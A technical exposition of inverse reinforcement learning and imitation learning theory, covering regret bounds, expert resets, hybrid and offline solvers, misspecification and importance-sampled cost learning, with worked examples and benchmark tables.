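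$$\max_{r}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N g_n(r) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N g_n(r_n),$$

the shortfall of its own choices against the best fixed reward in hindsight. In the commute, keeping the weight at −1 throughout would have earned an average of 0.9. The rewards actually proposed earned −1.5, because the policy beat the driver by 2.4 and 0.6 in alternate rounds. The regret is 2.4, and it doesn't shrink as the rounds go on.

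Small steps fix this problem. If the weight moves by $\eta$ times the difference in left turns, each round on the fast route lowers it by $2.4\eta$ and each round on the quiet route raises it by $0.6\eta$. So when the weight is near zero, it rises four times for every time it falls, and the learner ends up taking the fast route in one round out of five, as often as the driver does.

The same rule works for any linear reward. Let $v_n = \mu_E - \mu(\pi_n)$, so that $g_n(w) = w \cdot v_n$. The reward player moves from $w_n$ to $w_n + \eta v_n$ and, if this leaves the allowed set, goes to the nearest allowed point. For any fixed allowed $w$,

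$$\|w_{n+1} - w\|^2 \le \|w_n - w\|^2 - 2\eta\, v_n\cdot(w - w_n) + \eta^2\|v_n\|^2.$$

Let $D$ be the largest distance between two allowed weight vectors and $G$ the largest length of any $v_n$. Summing the inequality over $N$ rounds cancels the intermediate distances, so the average regret is at most $D^2/(2\eta N) + \eta G^2/2$. With step size $\eta = D/(G\sqrt N)$, this bound equals $DG/\sqrt N$. It holds for any policies, because the argument only requires the allowed set to be convex and bounded. In the lock example where the weight grew forever, the allowed weights were not bounded.

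### Adding the two errors

Suppose every policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's return under the reward it answers, so $g_n(r_n) \le \varepsilon$. Averaging over the rounds gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N g_n(r_n) \le \varepsilon.$$

Suppose also that the reward player's average regret is at most $\delta$. By the definition of regret,

$$\max_r \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N g_n(r) \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N g_n(r_n) + \delta \;\le\; \varepsilon + \delta.$$

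The mixture $\bar\pi$ picks each of the $N$ policies equally often, so its return is the average of theirs. The left-hand side is therefore its largest gap, and for every reward $r$ in the class,

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \le \varepsilon + \delta.$$

*Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) proves the theorem in essentially this form. The proof does not compare any policy with the best possible one.

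With $D = 2$ and $G = 5$, the regret is at most $10/\sqrt N$. If the policies fall short of the expert by at most $\varepsilon = 2$, the guarantee is 3 after 100 rounds, 2.5 after 400 and 2.1 after 10,000. It never goes below 2, however many rounds are run. After 25 rounds the solver's term is larger than the regret term, so further effort is better spent on the solver. Reducing its shortfall from 2 to 1 improves the guarantee after 400 rounds from 2.5 to 1.5.

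The guarantee depends much less on the solver than the biased gradients of maximum-entropy IRL might suggest. Biased updates can accumulate in the weights, but here the weights are bounded and the result concerns only returns. Occasional failures are also acceptable because the proof uses only the average of the gaps. One round in 400 with a shortfall of 200 adds 0.5 to the bound. Rounds in which the policy beats the expert count as negative gaps and can offset bad rounds. Ren and colleagues point out that this averaged condition is weaker than the per-round condition in Swamy and colleagues' 2023 proofs, and some of the algorithms they use can guarantee only the average.

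Unlike the solver error, the shortfall can also be measured. The demonstrations give an estimate of the expert's return under the proposed reward, and running the policy gives an estimate of the learner's return.

### Every reward the loop proposes

The solver has to compete with the expert under the rewards that the loop proposes, and these may look nothing like the true reward. Weights of 0.62 for samples and −0.88 for climbing would reproduce the rover expert's choices under the maximum-entropy model. The projection algorithm proposed weights of 1.0 and 1.15, then −0.075 and +0.075. The second reward has both signs reversed because it is meant to correct the current mixture, and the algorithm doesn't require it to be a plausible description of what the expert wants.

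A solver that performs well on sensible rewards may therefore fail inside the loop, and the reverse can also happen. The hill-climbing solver that got stuck at the foot under weights of 1 and −0.2 would find the best site under both of the projection algorithm's rewards, because neither reward puts a dip in the path up from the foot. Testing a solver on a few hand-written rewards beforehand gives little information about the $\varepsilon$ it will achieve.

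Ren and colleagues consider the effort of finding the optimal policy under such rewards unnecessary, but competing with the expert can still be hard. If the weight in the lock example is capped at 10, the expert earns 9 and a solver that never finds the combination earns nothing. The solver's $\varepsilon$ is then 9, so the failure that follows is consistent with the theorem. If no available policy can compete with the expert, as under misspecification, no solver can make $\varepsilon$ small.

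### A mixture, and very little about the reward

The theorem covers the mixture, which may behave very differently from any of its members. The rover's mixture matches the expert only because it goes to different sites on different trips. Under any reward, at least one member does at least as well as the mixture, but which one depends on the unknown true reward. Abbeel and Ng suggest letting a person inspect the policies and choose, and they show that $k+1$ candidates are enough.

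*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008) describes how to turn a mixture of policies into a single policy, which is a cleaner solution when the MDP is small. One way is to average the policies' visitation distributions into $\bar d(s,a)$ and choose action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\bar d(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\bar d(s,a')$. The resulting policy has the same visitation distribution as the mixture, and so the same returns. When the state space is large, $\bar d$ has too many entries to write down.

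Swamy and colleagues' 2021 paper gets a single policy by adding an entropy bonus to the policy player's objective and returning the best response to the average reward. The bonus keeps this policy from changing sharply when the reward changes slightly. It also distorts the game, so it has to be small, but a smaller bonus makes the policy less stable. For a final per-step gap of $\delta$, the proof requires solving the game with the bonus to within an error proportional to $\delta^3$. Halving the final gap therefore requires an error eight times smaller, compared with two times smaller for a mixture.

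The last reward learned in the loop carries no guarantee. A capable solver trained on the rover's second reward would visit the ledge on every trip, while the expert goes there on one trip in twenty. The third reward, about −0.025 for samples and −0.014 for climbing, would keep the rover at the foot. Abbeel and Ng say their theory guarantees nothing about the weights, although the ones they found in the driving simulator mostly made sense. For example, the careful driving style had a negative weight on collisions.

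The average reward $\bar r$ does have a guarantee, and here near-optimal policies give something that expert-competitive ones don't. Suppose the reward class is convex and contains the zero reward, under which every gap is zero. The best fixed reward in hindsight then earns at least zero, so the proposed rewards earn at least $-\delta$ on average. In other words, the policies beat the expert by at most $\delta$ on average under the rewards they answered. If each policy is also within $\varepsilon_P$ of optimal, then no policy could have beaten the expert by more than $\delta + \varepsilon_P$ on average. The best achievable return is a convex function of the reward, so the same limit holds for the average reward:

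$$\max_\pi J(\pi, \bar r) - J(\pi_E, \bar r) \le \delta + \varepsilon_P.$$

The expert is thus nearly optimal under $\bar r$. This argument fails if the policies only compete with the expert, because a better policy may exist that the solver never found. Even with a perfect solver, the expert's near-optimality may mean little, because the proposed rewards can cancel out and leave $\bar r$ close to the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal.

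### Answering afresh or learning gradually

All the algorithms so far are dual methods, in which each new reward may bring a completely different policy. In a primal method the policy changes gradually. The policy player fixes $\pi_n$ before $r_n$ arrives, and its own regret has to be small:

$$\max_\pi \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^N \big(J(\pi, r_n) - J(\pi_n, r_n)\big) \le \varepsilon.$$

If the expert's policy is among those available, it is one of the fixed policies in this comparison, so the average gap to the expert is also at most $\varepsilon$ and the additive bound applies unchanged.

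In the commute, a gradual learner might begin by taking the fast route half the time, for an average of 1.5 left turns. The reward player chooses −1, and the learner takes the fast route slightly less often. This continues until the learner takes it about one fifth of the time. The reward then starts to alternate between −1 and +1, and the policy barely changes. Each late policy resembles the driver's, whereas the exact answers took the fast route either always or never.

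This arrangement also makes it easy to choose a single policy. The reward player finds the most damaging reward for each policy, so the learner knows every policy's worst-case gap without knowing the true reward. These gaps average at most $\varepsilon$, so the policy with the smallest gap meets the guarantee. Swamy and colleagues' 2021 proof uses this choice.

A gradual learner must still explore, even though it doesn't compute a full solution in every round. Ren and colleagues observe that even if the reward player always proposed the true reward, a no-regret learner would eventually have to find the optimal policy for that reward. They also found that, during the first 100,000 interactions of a gradual method on continuous control tasks, the reward player kept identifying new differences between learner and expert and changed the reward faster than the policy could adapt.

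Whether the learner can attain small regret depends on how it represents its policy. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, update the policy and the cost function (a reward with its sign reversed) together in small random steps, and they prove bounds on how fast the pair converges. They work with visitation distributions in a finite MDP, where the return is linear in what the learner adjusts, and they assume a simulator that can sample the next state from any state and action. For a neural network policy, the return is not concave in the parameters, so small gradient steps are no longer known to have small regret, and there is no known $\varepsilon$ to use in the bound.

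## How hard is it to find such a policy, and how much do the expert's demonstrations help?

The additive bound requires only that each policy do about as well as the expert under the reward it was trained on. If the solver ignores the demonstrations while searching for such a policy, the number of environment steps it needs can still grow exponentially with the horizon. Starting the search from states that the expert visited makes this number polynomial, but requires a simulator that can put the agent in any state. Other methods add the demonstrations to the solver's training data and need no such simulator, but they rely on stronger assumptions or are supported only by experiments.

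### A tree with one rewarding leaf

Swamy and colleagues use a tree to prove that the standard loop can need exponentially many interactions. Each node offers the same $|A|$ actions, each leading to a different child, so after $T$ actions the agent reaches one of $|A|^T$ leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. The reward class contains one reward per leaf, which is 1 at that leaf and 0 elsewhere. Under the true reward, only the expert's path has a nonzero return, so every other path falls short of the expert by $V_{\max}$, the best achievable return. To return a policy within $0.5\,V_{\max}$ of the expert, the loop needs $\Omega(|A|^T)$ interactions, or at least a constant multiple of the number of leaves.

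The proof covers dual and primal methods. A dual method has to search the leaves again for every new reward. A primal method averages the rewards, so several leaves may give a reward, but some may give more than others, and the solver has to visit all of them to find the best.

The lock with 20 binary choices is a tree of this kind. A solver that tries the combinations in random order, without repeating any, needs 524,288 attempts on average, or about 10.5 million steps. With 40 choices it needs about 550 billion attempts.

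The loop generated the reward, so it could in principle look up which leaf gives the reward. It lacks the sequence of actions that leads there, which the demonstrations contain. Behavioural cloning would solve the tree from one demonstration without any interaction. The theorem therefore limits the standard loop, whose solver does not use the demonstrations, and not imitation in general.

### Starting from the expert's states

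An expert reset starts a practice episode in a state from the demonstrations. In the lock example, with an expert who always opens the lock, the learner starts one step before the end, tries both actions and keeps the one that opens it. It then starts two steps before the end, tries both actions, and finishes each attempt with the action it has just learned. Working back to the beginning takes 40 attempts and 420 steps.

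The proposed reward function might also assign 2 to some leaf on the far side of the tree. This search would almost certainly miss that leaf, and the learner would get 1 where the optimum is 2. That is good enough for imitation, because the expert also gets 1. Swamy and colleagues overlooked this in an earlier draft, concluding that expert resets could not speed up dual methods, where the expert may be far from optimal under the reward function given to the solver. They reversed this conclusion once they saw that an expert-competitive policy suffices.

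Their algorithm MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) turns the backward search into a general method. It learns a separate policy for every time step, beginning with the last. For step $t$ it does the following:

1. Put the agent in a state that the expert visited at step $t$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for steps $t+1$ to $T$.
3. After many such attempts, choose the policy for step $t$ that comes closest to the expert's action under the least favourable reward in the class.

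Let $Q_f(s,a)$ be the total reward $f$ that the agent collects by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the later policies. The error left at step $t$ is

$$\varepsilon_t = \max_f\; \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q_f(s, a_E) - Q_f(s, \pi_t(s))\big],$$

where $s$ ranges over the expert's states at step $t$ and $a_E$ is the expert's action. With probability at least $1-\delta$, MMDP brings this error below $\varepsilon$ using at most

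$$O\Big(\frac{T^3 |A|^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}\Big)$$

interactions, where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{R}|$ are the numbers of policies and rewards to choose from. The logarithm appears because the learner has to estimate one payoff for every pair of policy and reward. Each payoff adds up as many as $T$ rewards, and a weight of up to $|A|$ corrects for the random first action. Estimating all the payoffs to within $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $(T|A|/\varepsilon)^2$ attempts, each up to $T$ steps long. MMDP repeats this for all $T$ time steps, so the total grows as $T^4$.

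This version of MMDP picks a new least favourable reward at each time step, so it produces a sequence of policies but no single reward. The dual version changes the reward only after a full backward pass, as in the ordinary loop, so each round requires a full pass.

### What an early mistake costs

The errors at the separate steps add up to a bound on the imitation gap. The gap equals a sum over the expert's time steps, in which each term is what the learner loses by taking its own action in the expert's state and then carrying on in its own way. Each term is at most $T\varepsilon_t$. With $\bar\varepsilon$ for the average of the $\varepsilon_t$,

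$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} T\varepsilon_t \;=\; \bar\varepsilon\, T^2.$$

The factor $T^2$ greatly increases the number of interactions the polynomial guarantee requires. To guarantee a gap of at most $g$, the error at each step must be about $g/T^2$, so the sample bound grows as $T^8|A|^2/g^2$. For 100 steps, two actions and a gap of 1, that is $4\times10^{16}$ interactions before constants and logarithms. This is far below the $10^{30}$ leaves of the corresponding tree, but still too many to run. The lock needs so few steps because it is deterministic.

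Swamy and colleagues also show that $T^2$ is the correct order. For example, an expert walks along a cliff and never steps off, and an agent that does step off loses 1 in every remaining step. With a horizon of 100, a learner that steps off with probability 0.1 at the first step but copies the expert everywhere else loses 10 on average. Its error is 0.1 in the game for step 1 and 0 in the games for steps 2 to 100, so $\bar\varepsilon = 0.001$ and the loss equals $0.001 \times 100^2$.

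Researchers call this effect compounding errors, because the loss from one mistake keeps growing until the episode ends. Expert resets make the search easier, but they can also make a serious mistake at the first state look small during training. The error is averaged over the expert's states, and the first state is only one hundredth of that average. If every practice episode began at the ordinary start, the measured error would be 0.1 per step, and a bound linear in the horizon would give the same loss of 10.

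Behavioural cloning also has a quadratic bound, and it needs no simulator. MMDP still has an advantage whenever the learner's earlier actions can make up for its later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with three rows of states. At each step the agent moves up a row, moves down a row or stays. It earns 1 for each step it spends in either of the top two rows, and the expert always stays in the middle one. Suppose there are 50 steps, the policy for step 2 moves down with probability 0.1, and all later policies stay in their row. Cloning trains the policy for step 1 to stay in the middle, as the expert does, and the learner loses $0.1 \times 49 = 4.9$ on average. MMDP tests first actions together with the flawed policy for step 2. An agent that begins by moving up can slip only as far as the middle row, so MMDP moves up and matches the expert's return. At the cliff no first action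 can make up for a later fall, so MMDP does no better than cloning there.

### One policy for all steps

For a robot task that lasts 1,000 steps, MMDP would have to learn 1,000 policies, while NRMM (No-Regret Moment Matching) learns only one. In each round, NRMM picks a time step at random, resets the agent to one of the expert's states from that step, takes a random action and follows the previous round's policy to the end. It then chooses a reward that separates the learner from the expert and scores the recorded attempts with it. The policy update, which must follow a no-regret rule, uses the attempts from all rounds so far.

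Each round of NRMM has the same sample bound as one step of MMDP, but the number of rounds depends on the problem, because NRMM has to run until its average regret is small enough. The imitation gap is again at most $\bar\varepsilon T^2$, where $\bar\varepsilon$ is now the average regret, and the cliff again shows that this order is correct.

Neither algorithm protects the learner against an early mistake as well as ordinary starts do. FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) therefore mixes the two kinds of start. With probability $\alpha$ an episode begins in one of the expert's states, and otherwise it begins normally. If $\bar\varepsilon_{RL}$ is the average error per step from ordinary starts, some policy in the run has a gap of at most

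$$\min\big(\bar\varepsilon\, T^2,\; \bar\varepsilon_{RL}\, T\big).$$

This theorem is weak because it takes the better of two bounds after the fact and doesn't establish that training on the mixture makes either error small. Swamy and colleagues explain that they couldn't prove more because good performance on a mixture of two starting distributions doesn't imply a useful bound on either, at least for policies as flexible as neural networks.

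They tested FILTER on three simulated walking tasks (Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and two large mazes for a four-legged robot. On the walking tasks, the learners had 25 demonstrations each, and the environment occasionally replaced their chosen action with a random one. Without these random actions, behavioural cloning already matches the expert. Over ten random seeds, FILTER found strong policies much faster than the same method without resets on four of the five tasks, and also beat behavioural cloning on those tasks. For walking, $\alpha = 0.5$ worked better than $\alpha = 1$, perhaps because the robot has to accelerate from a standstill before it can match the expert's gait. In the mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, $\alpha = 1$ worked better.

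FILTER's resets need only the states in the demonstrations, so it suits recordings that lack action labels. However, it needs a simulator that accepts any starting state. Most simulators do, but such resets aren't generally possible in the physical world. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can place a robot in mid-air, halfway through a backflip.

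### Training on the expert's transitions

A learner that cannot start from the expert's states can still train on them. Hybrid reinforcement learning adds the expert's transitions (state, action, next state) to the replay buffer, the store of past experience that the solver trains on. The critic then learns where the proposed reward is high before the learner has visited those states. This method needs the expert's actions as well as the states.

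HyPE (Hybrid Policy Emulation), by Ren and colleagues, uses such a solver in the inner loop. For the theory they choose an algorithm called HyQ. After $M$ of its updates on a proposed reward, the average policy falls short of the expert by at most $T^2\,O(1/\sqrt M)$ under that reward. Inserting this into the additive bound gives

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \;\le\; T^2\, O\Big(\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\Big) + \delta,$$

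with $\delta$ for the reward player's average regret. Here $M \approx T^2$ updates keep the solver's term linear in the horizon. For 100 steps that means about 10,000 updates per reward, constants aside, and reducing the term from 100 to 10 takes a million.

These numbers hold only under strong assumptions. One is Bellman completeness, which means that if the critic can represent an estimate of the action values, it can also represent the result of applying one dynamic programming step to it. The other is low bilinear rank, which limits how many essentially different situations the learner has to explore. Both are hard to verify for a neural network. Ren and colleagues accept that HyPE's efficiency depends on the solver inside it, and that a user has to check that the task meets the solver's assumptions.

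Their second algorithm, HyPER, recovers the benefit of resets without a resettable world. It learns a model of the transitions from a mixture of learner and expert data, then trains the policy inside that model, where resets to the expert's states cost nothing. Real interaction serves to evaluate the policy and correct the model. The bound on the gap is

$$\big(\bar\varepsilon_\pi + 2\sqrt{\bar\varepsilon_M}\big)\,T^2 + \delta,$$

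where $\bar\varepsilon_\pi$ is the average error of the policy search and $\bar\varepsilon_M$ that of the model. The square root makes the model's accuracy critical. Over 100 steps, a model error of 0.0001 contributes $2 \times 0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 200$, the largest gap possible with rewards between −1 and 1. To bring this contribution down to 10, the model error must fall to $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$. The approach makes most sense where people can model the dynamics well, or where one robot does many tasks in the same kitchen and can reuse the model for all of them.

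In experiments, the methods need far less accuracy than the bounds suggest. Ren and colleagues gave each learner 64 demonstrations on four walking tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, again with random disturbances. HyPE and HyPER reached the expert's performance sooner than ordinary IRL, FILTER and behavioural cloning, and their advantage was larger on harder tasks. HyPER ran for 150,000 environment steps and the others for a million. HyPE and HyPER have no better worst-case bound than FILTER, so Ren and colleagues suspect that the expert's actions explain the advantage.

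The large mazes separate the effects of resets and expert transitions. FILTER scored zero there, as did every other interactive baseline. Its strong maze results in the original experiments came from combining resets with expert transitions in the replay buffer. HyPE, which has the transitions but no resets, made some progress but stayed below behavioural cloning. HyPE with resets beat cloning. HyPER beat it too, without resetting the real environment and with roughly a tenth of the interaction. However, resets inside the model could help only once the demonstrations covered the maze, so HyPER first trained its model on about 80,000 recorded transitions. Smaller samples left parts of the maze, such as one corner, almost without data.

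### A better target for the critic

Adding expert transitions to the buffer takes a few lines of code, and Wu and Choudhury (2024), in *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping*, measured how much it contributes on its own. They also add a second change. A critic learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of what happens next. It takes the next state, asks the current policy for an action there, and uses that action's estimated value as a target. A poor policy suggests a poor action, so the target is too low even in states where the expert did well, and the low target in turn gives the policy little reason to improve. In the demonstrations, though, the expert's next action is on record. Wu and Choudhury combine the two actions in a new target:

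$$V(s') = \alpha \log\Big(e^{Q(s',a_E)/\alpha} + e^{Q(s',\tilde a)/\alpha}\Big).$$

Here $a_E$ is the expert's next action, $\tilde a$ is the policy's, and $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy (not FILTER's reset probability). The formula is a soft maximum. With $\alpha = 1$ and estimated values of 10 for the expert's action and 4 for the policy's, the target is 10.002, so the policy's worse action hardly affects it. If the policy finds a better action than the expert's, the target depends mostly on the policy's action.

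The table gives the number of iterations until the learner reaches 70 percent of the expert's return, averaged over five seeds. In each iteration the policy trains on 5,000 environment steps.

| Task | Standard loop | With expert transitions | With expert transitions and new target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 126 | 83 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 245 | 234 | 115 |
| Walker2d | 296 | 160 | 88 |
| Ant | 242 | 129 | 93 |

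Together the changes speed up learning by a factor of 2.1 to 18. On HalfCheetah, the expert transitions alone barely help, and nearly all of the gain comes from the new target. In a small tree where Wu and Choudhury deliberately slowed the policy down, the new target helped most when the policy lagged furthest behind the critic, as their explanation predicts.

Buffers with 25, 50 and 75 percent expert data did about equally well, but expert data alone gave worse results. The critic is then never trained on low-reward states, so nothing lowers its estimates for states the expert avoids. Wu and Choudhury offer no performance guarantee. On Walker2d, with one variant of the reward update, the new target improved the quantity that the method was optimising but not the robot's actual return.

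### Assuming the worst about untried actions

The critic can learn from expert transitions which path is good, but these transitions contain no evidence that the other paths are bad. Wu and colleagues observe that in the tree, an ordinary solver with the expert's path in its buffer may still try every other branch before settling on the right one. They propose making the critic pessimistic, so that it gives low values to actions for which it has no data.

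Offline reinforcement learning already works this way. It trains a policy on a fixed dataset with no chance to test it, so it must not rely on optimistic guesses about actions missing from the data. One formal version chooses the critic by

$$\hat Q \in \arg\min_{Q}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[Q(s,\pi(s)) - Q(s,a)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[(Q - \mathcal{T}^\pi Q)(s,a)^2\big].$$

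The first term makes the current policy $\pi$ look as bad as possible compared with the actions in the dataset $\mathcal D$. The second keeps the critic consistent with the recorded rewards and transitions, where $\mathcal{T}^\pi$ is one dynamic programming step under $\pi$ and $\beta$ sets how strictly this consistency is enforced. In the tree, the dataset contains no right turns, so the critic can assign the lowest possible value to every right turn. The policy then goes left immediately, without visiting any other leaf.

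These low values may well be wrong, because a proposed reward can be higher elsewhere. Such errors do not harm imitation, but such a solver cannot be used to determine whether the reward explains the expert's behavior.

Wu and colleagues use existing offline algorithms in the inner loop. After each round, they run the new policy in the environment and add the resulting data to the buffer, so that the learner also trains on recovering from its own mistakes. The next table shows how many iterations each algorithm needed to hold 90 percent of the expert's performance for five iterations in a row. The baseline is soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, with expert transitions in its buffer.

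| Inner-loop algorithm | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC (baseline) | 148 | 92 | 597 | 113 |
| CQL | 99 | 48 | 107 | 52 |
| IQL | 78 | 180 | 6 | 16 |
| AWAC | 141 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| LB-SAC | 25 | 150 | 34 | 26 |

The offline algorithms are faster in 14 of 16 cases, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more, and slower in two, both on HalfCheetah. With only three or four seeds per entry, the small difference between AWAC and the baseline on Hopper is not meaningful. On a small maze, CQL in the inner loop reached 97 percent of the expert's performance, compared with 74 percent for behavioural cloning and 21 percent for the SAC baseline. CQL can also recover from disturbances despite its pessimism. On HalfCheetah with a 1 percent chance of a random action at every step, it reached 107 percent, compared with 100 percent for the baseline and 78 percent for cloning.

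No theorem accompanies these results. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.61 between how fast an algorithm learns in ordinary offline use and how fast it learns inside IRL, and they expect better offline algorithms to improve IRL. But the correlation pools four tasks, and the algorithms' ranking can reverse within a single task. On Walker2d, CQL learned the fastest of the four offline algorithms in ordinary use but the slowest inside IRL.

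### When the learner cannot do what the expert does

All of these methods assume that the learner could follow the expert's path if it knew how. This assumption fails under misspecification, for instance when a person demonstrates a movement that the robot has too few joints to copy. Wu and colleagues doubt that pessimism is the right approach here, because the learner may have to reach the goal by a different route, which a pessimistic critic would discourage.

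*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) begins with a negative result from Jia and colleagues. For any number $C$ up to $2^T$, there are problems with two actions per step and $C$ candidate policies, none of them the expert's, in which every algorithm needs a number of queries proportional to $C$ to find a policy within 1/4 of the best. This holds even if the algorithm is given the true reward, can reset the simulator to any state, and can get the exact value of any action from the expert. So no algorithm is fast without further assumptions about the problem, whereas the tree shows only that two particular algorithms are slow.

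Interaction and computation, not demonstrations, limit the search for such a policy. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe a tournament that compares every pair of candidate policies and needs only a modest number of demonstrations. Its error is at most a constant multiple of the mismatch between the expert's visitation distribution and the closest candidate's, plus a sampling term. But a million candidates form about 500 billion pairs, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

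Their additional assumption concerns whether the learner can improve, not whether it can imitate. The advantage $A^\pi_r(s,a)$ is the extra return from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. Reward-agnostic policy completeness holds approximately if the following error is small:

$$\varepsilon_\Pi = \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, r \in \mathcal R}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\max_a A^\pi_r(s,a)\big] - \max_{\pi' \in \Pi}\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^\pi_r(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

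The states $s$ come from the expert. The first term is the improvement from choosing the best action separately in every state. The second is the improvement available within the learner's policy class $\Pi$. The error $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is the largest difference between them over all policies and rewards that the loop might produce. It can be zero even if the expert's policy lies outside the class, provided that other actions do equally well.

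Their algorithm GUITAR (Guiding Imitaters with Arbitrary Roll-ins) updates the reward by a no-regret rule and runs a backward search, like MMDP's, from a chosen set of reset states. If those are the expert's states and demonstrations are unlimited, then after $N$ rounds

$$J(\pi_E, r) - J(\bar\pi, r) \;\le\; T\varepsilon_\Pi + T^2\varepsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{N}},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the backward search. More interaction reduces the middle term and more rounds reduce the last. Nothing reduces the first except a richer policy class or a smaller reward class. For 100 steps, with $\varepsilon_\Pi = 0.05$, $\varepsilon = 0.0005$, $\ln|\mathcal R| = 10$ and 1,000 rounds, the terms are 5, 5 and 10.

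Espinosa-Dice and colleagues regard the condition as met if $\varepsilon_\Pi$ stays below some constant as the horizon grows, since the first term is then linear in $T$. The bound is informative only if this constant is small. They assume rewards between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed $T$, and with $\varepsilon_\Pi \ge 1$ the bound allows any possible gap. In the worst case $\varepsilon_\Pi$ equals $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

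A fork in a corridor shows how the condition can fail. At the first of 100 steps, a robot has to turn left or right. One side is blocked, with equal chances for each, and only the expert can see which. The open side gives a reward of 1 per step. If the robot turns back after a wrong guess, it loses two steps, so its loss averages 1 over right and wrong guesses. If it stays in the dead end, it loses nearly all the reward, and the average loss is about 50. The robot doesn't learn to turn back from expert resets, because the expert never enters a dead end and so no practice episode begins there. In the bound, a policy that stays in the dead end has a completeness error of about 0.5, which allows a gap of 50, while one that turns back has an error of 0.01, which allows a gap of 1. But $\varepsilon_\Pi$ is set by the worst policy in the class, whatever the learner has learned. Espinosa-Dice and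 colleagues list as a limitation that their analysis leaves out the learner's ability to recover from mistakes.

If the expert's states are poor places to practise, resetting to other states may work better. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues blocked a maze so that the robot could not take the expert's route, and had GUITAR reset the robot to states from a weaker policy that took an open route. GUITAR was the only interactive method to solve the maze. In another maze, a safety rule kept the robot out of the lower half, and resetting it to the part of the expert's route that was still allowed sped up learning. They also changed the robot's limb lengths and joint ranges so that the expert's poses became impossible, which rules out FILTER. Resetting to states from a reasonably good policy for the altered robot again sped up learning.

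Even without misspecification, covering more of the expert's states doesn't always help. In the large mazes, resetting to states from the short demonstrations alone worked about as well as resetting to states from all of them, while resetting to states from the long ones alone failed. The states in the short demonstrations were closer to the goals.

These resets still need a simulator that accepts any state, and they need data from some policy that the learner could follow. Recordings of mediocre driving or clumsy remote control may serve, because GUITAR uses them only as starting points and never treats them as examples for the reward learner. Their value depends on how well they cover the expert's states. Let $C_B$ be the largest ratio between how often the expert visits a state and how often the other policy does. With $n_E$ expert transitions and $n_B$ others, and with $C = \ln(|\Pi||\mathcal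 R|/\delta)$, the extra data provably help if

$$C_B\Big(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{C}{n_E+n_B}}\Big) < 1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{C}{n_E}}.$$

Suppose $C = 100$. With 100 expert transitions and 9,900 others, the condition holds for ratios up to 1.8. With 10,000 expert transitions, it can hold only for ratios below 1.1, however much other data there is. The guarantee thus covers only data that closely resemble the expert's. It does not cover the blocked maze, where the weaker policy took a different route by design.

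## Can a deliberately limited planner be enough?

Some methods use a suboptimal solver and account for its limits. Guided cost learning takes samples from a partially trained policy and weights them to approximate samples from the optimal one. Other methods shorten the planning horizon, or plan carefully for a few steps and with less computation after that.

### Reweighting the samples of an unfinished policy

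The reward learner needs the optimal policy's average features, which it can estimate without having the policy itself. When transitions are deterministic, maximum-entropy IRL gives a trajectory $\tau$ the probability $p(\tau) = \exp(R_\theta(\tau))/Z$, where $R_\theta(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $Z$, the partition function, is the sum of $\exp(R_\theta)$ over all trajectories. Calculating $\exp(R_\theta)$ for one trajectory is easy, but $Z$ usually has too many terms to add up. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) still lists estimating $Z$ as a key challenge.

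Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, use importance sampling. They draw trajectories from whatever policy they have, which produces $\tau$ with probability $q(\tau)$, and give each sample the weight $u_j = \exp(R_\theta(\tau_j))/q(\tau_j)$. The reward update becomes

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau^E_i) \;-\; \frac{\sum_j u_j\, \nabla_\theta R_\theta(\tau_j)}{\sum_j u_j},$$

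where the $\tau^E_i$ are the demonstrations. A trajectory that the policy produces too rarely gets a large weight, and one that it produces too often gets a small weight. In the expected value of each weighted term, $q$ cancels and leaves $\exp(R_\theta)$. The average weight estimates $Z$, so with enough samples the ratio approaches the average under the optimal policy.

In the commute example, the proposed reward gives the fast route −2 and the quiet route −3, and the optimal policy takes the fast route on 73 percent of trips. Suppose the unfinished policy takes it on only 5 percent. A hundred trips would include about five fast ones, each with a weight of $e^{-2}/0.05 = 2.71$, and 95 quiet ones, each with a weight of $e^{-3}/0.95 = 0.052$. The fast trips account for 13.5 of the total weight of 18.5, which is the correct 73 percent.

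*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, points out that the estimate of $Z$ is unbiased only if $q(\tau) > 0$ for every trajectory. If the policy never takes the fast route, weighting the samples cannot correct for its absence.

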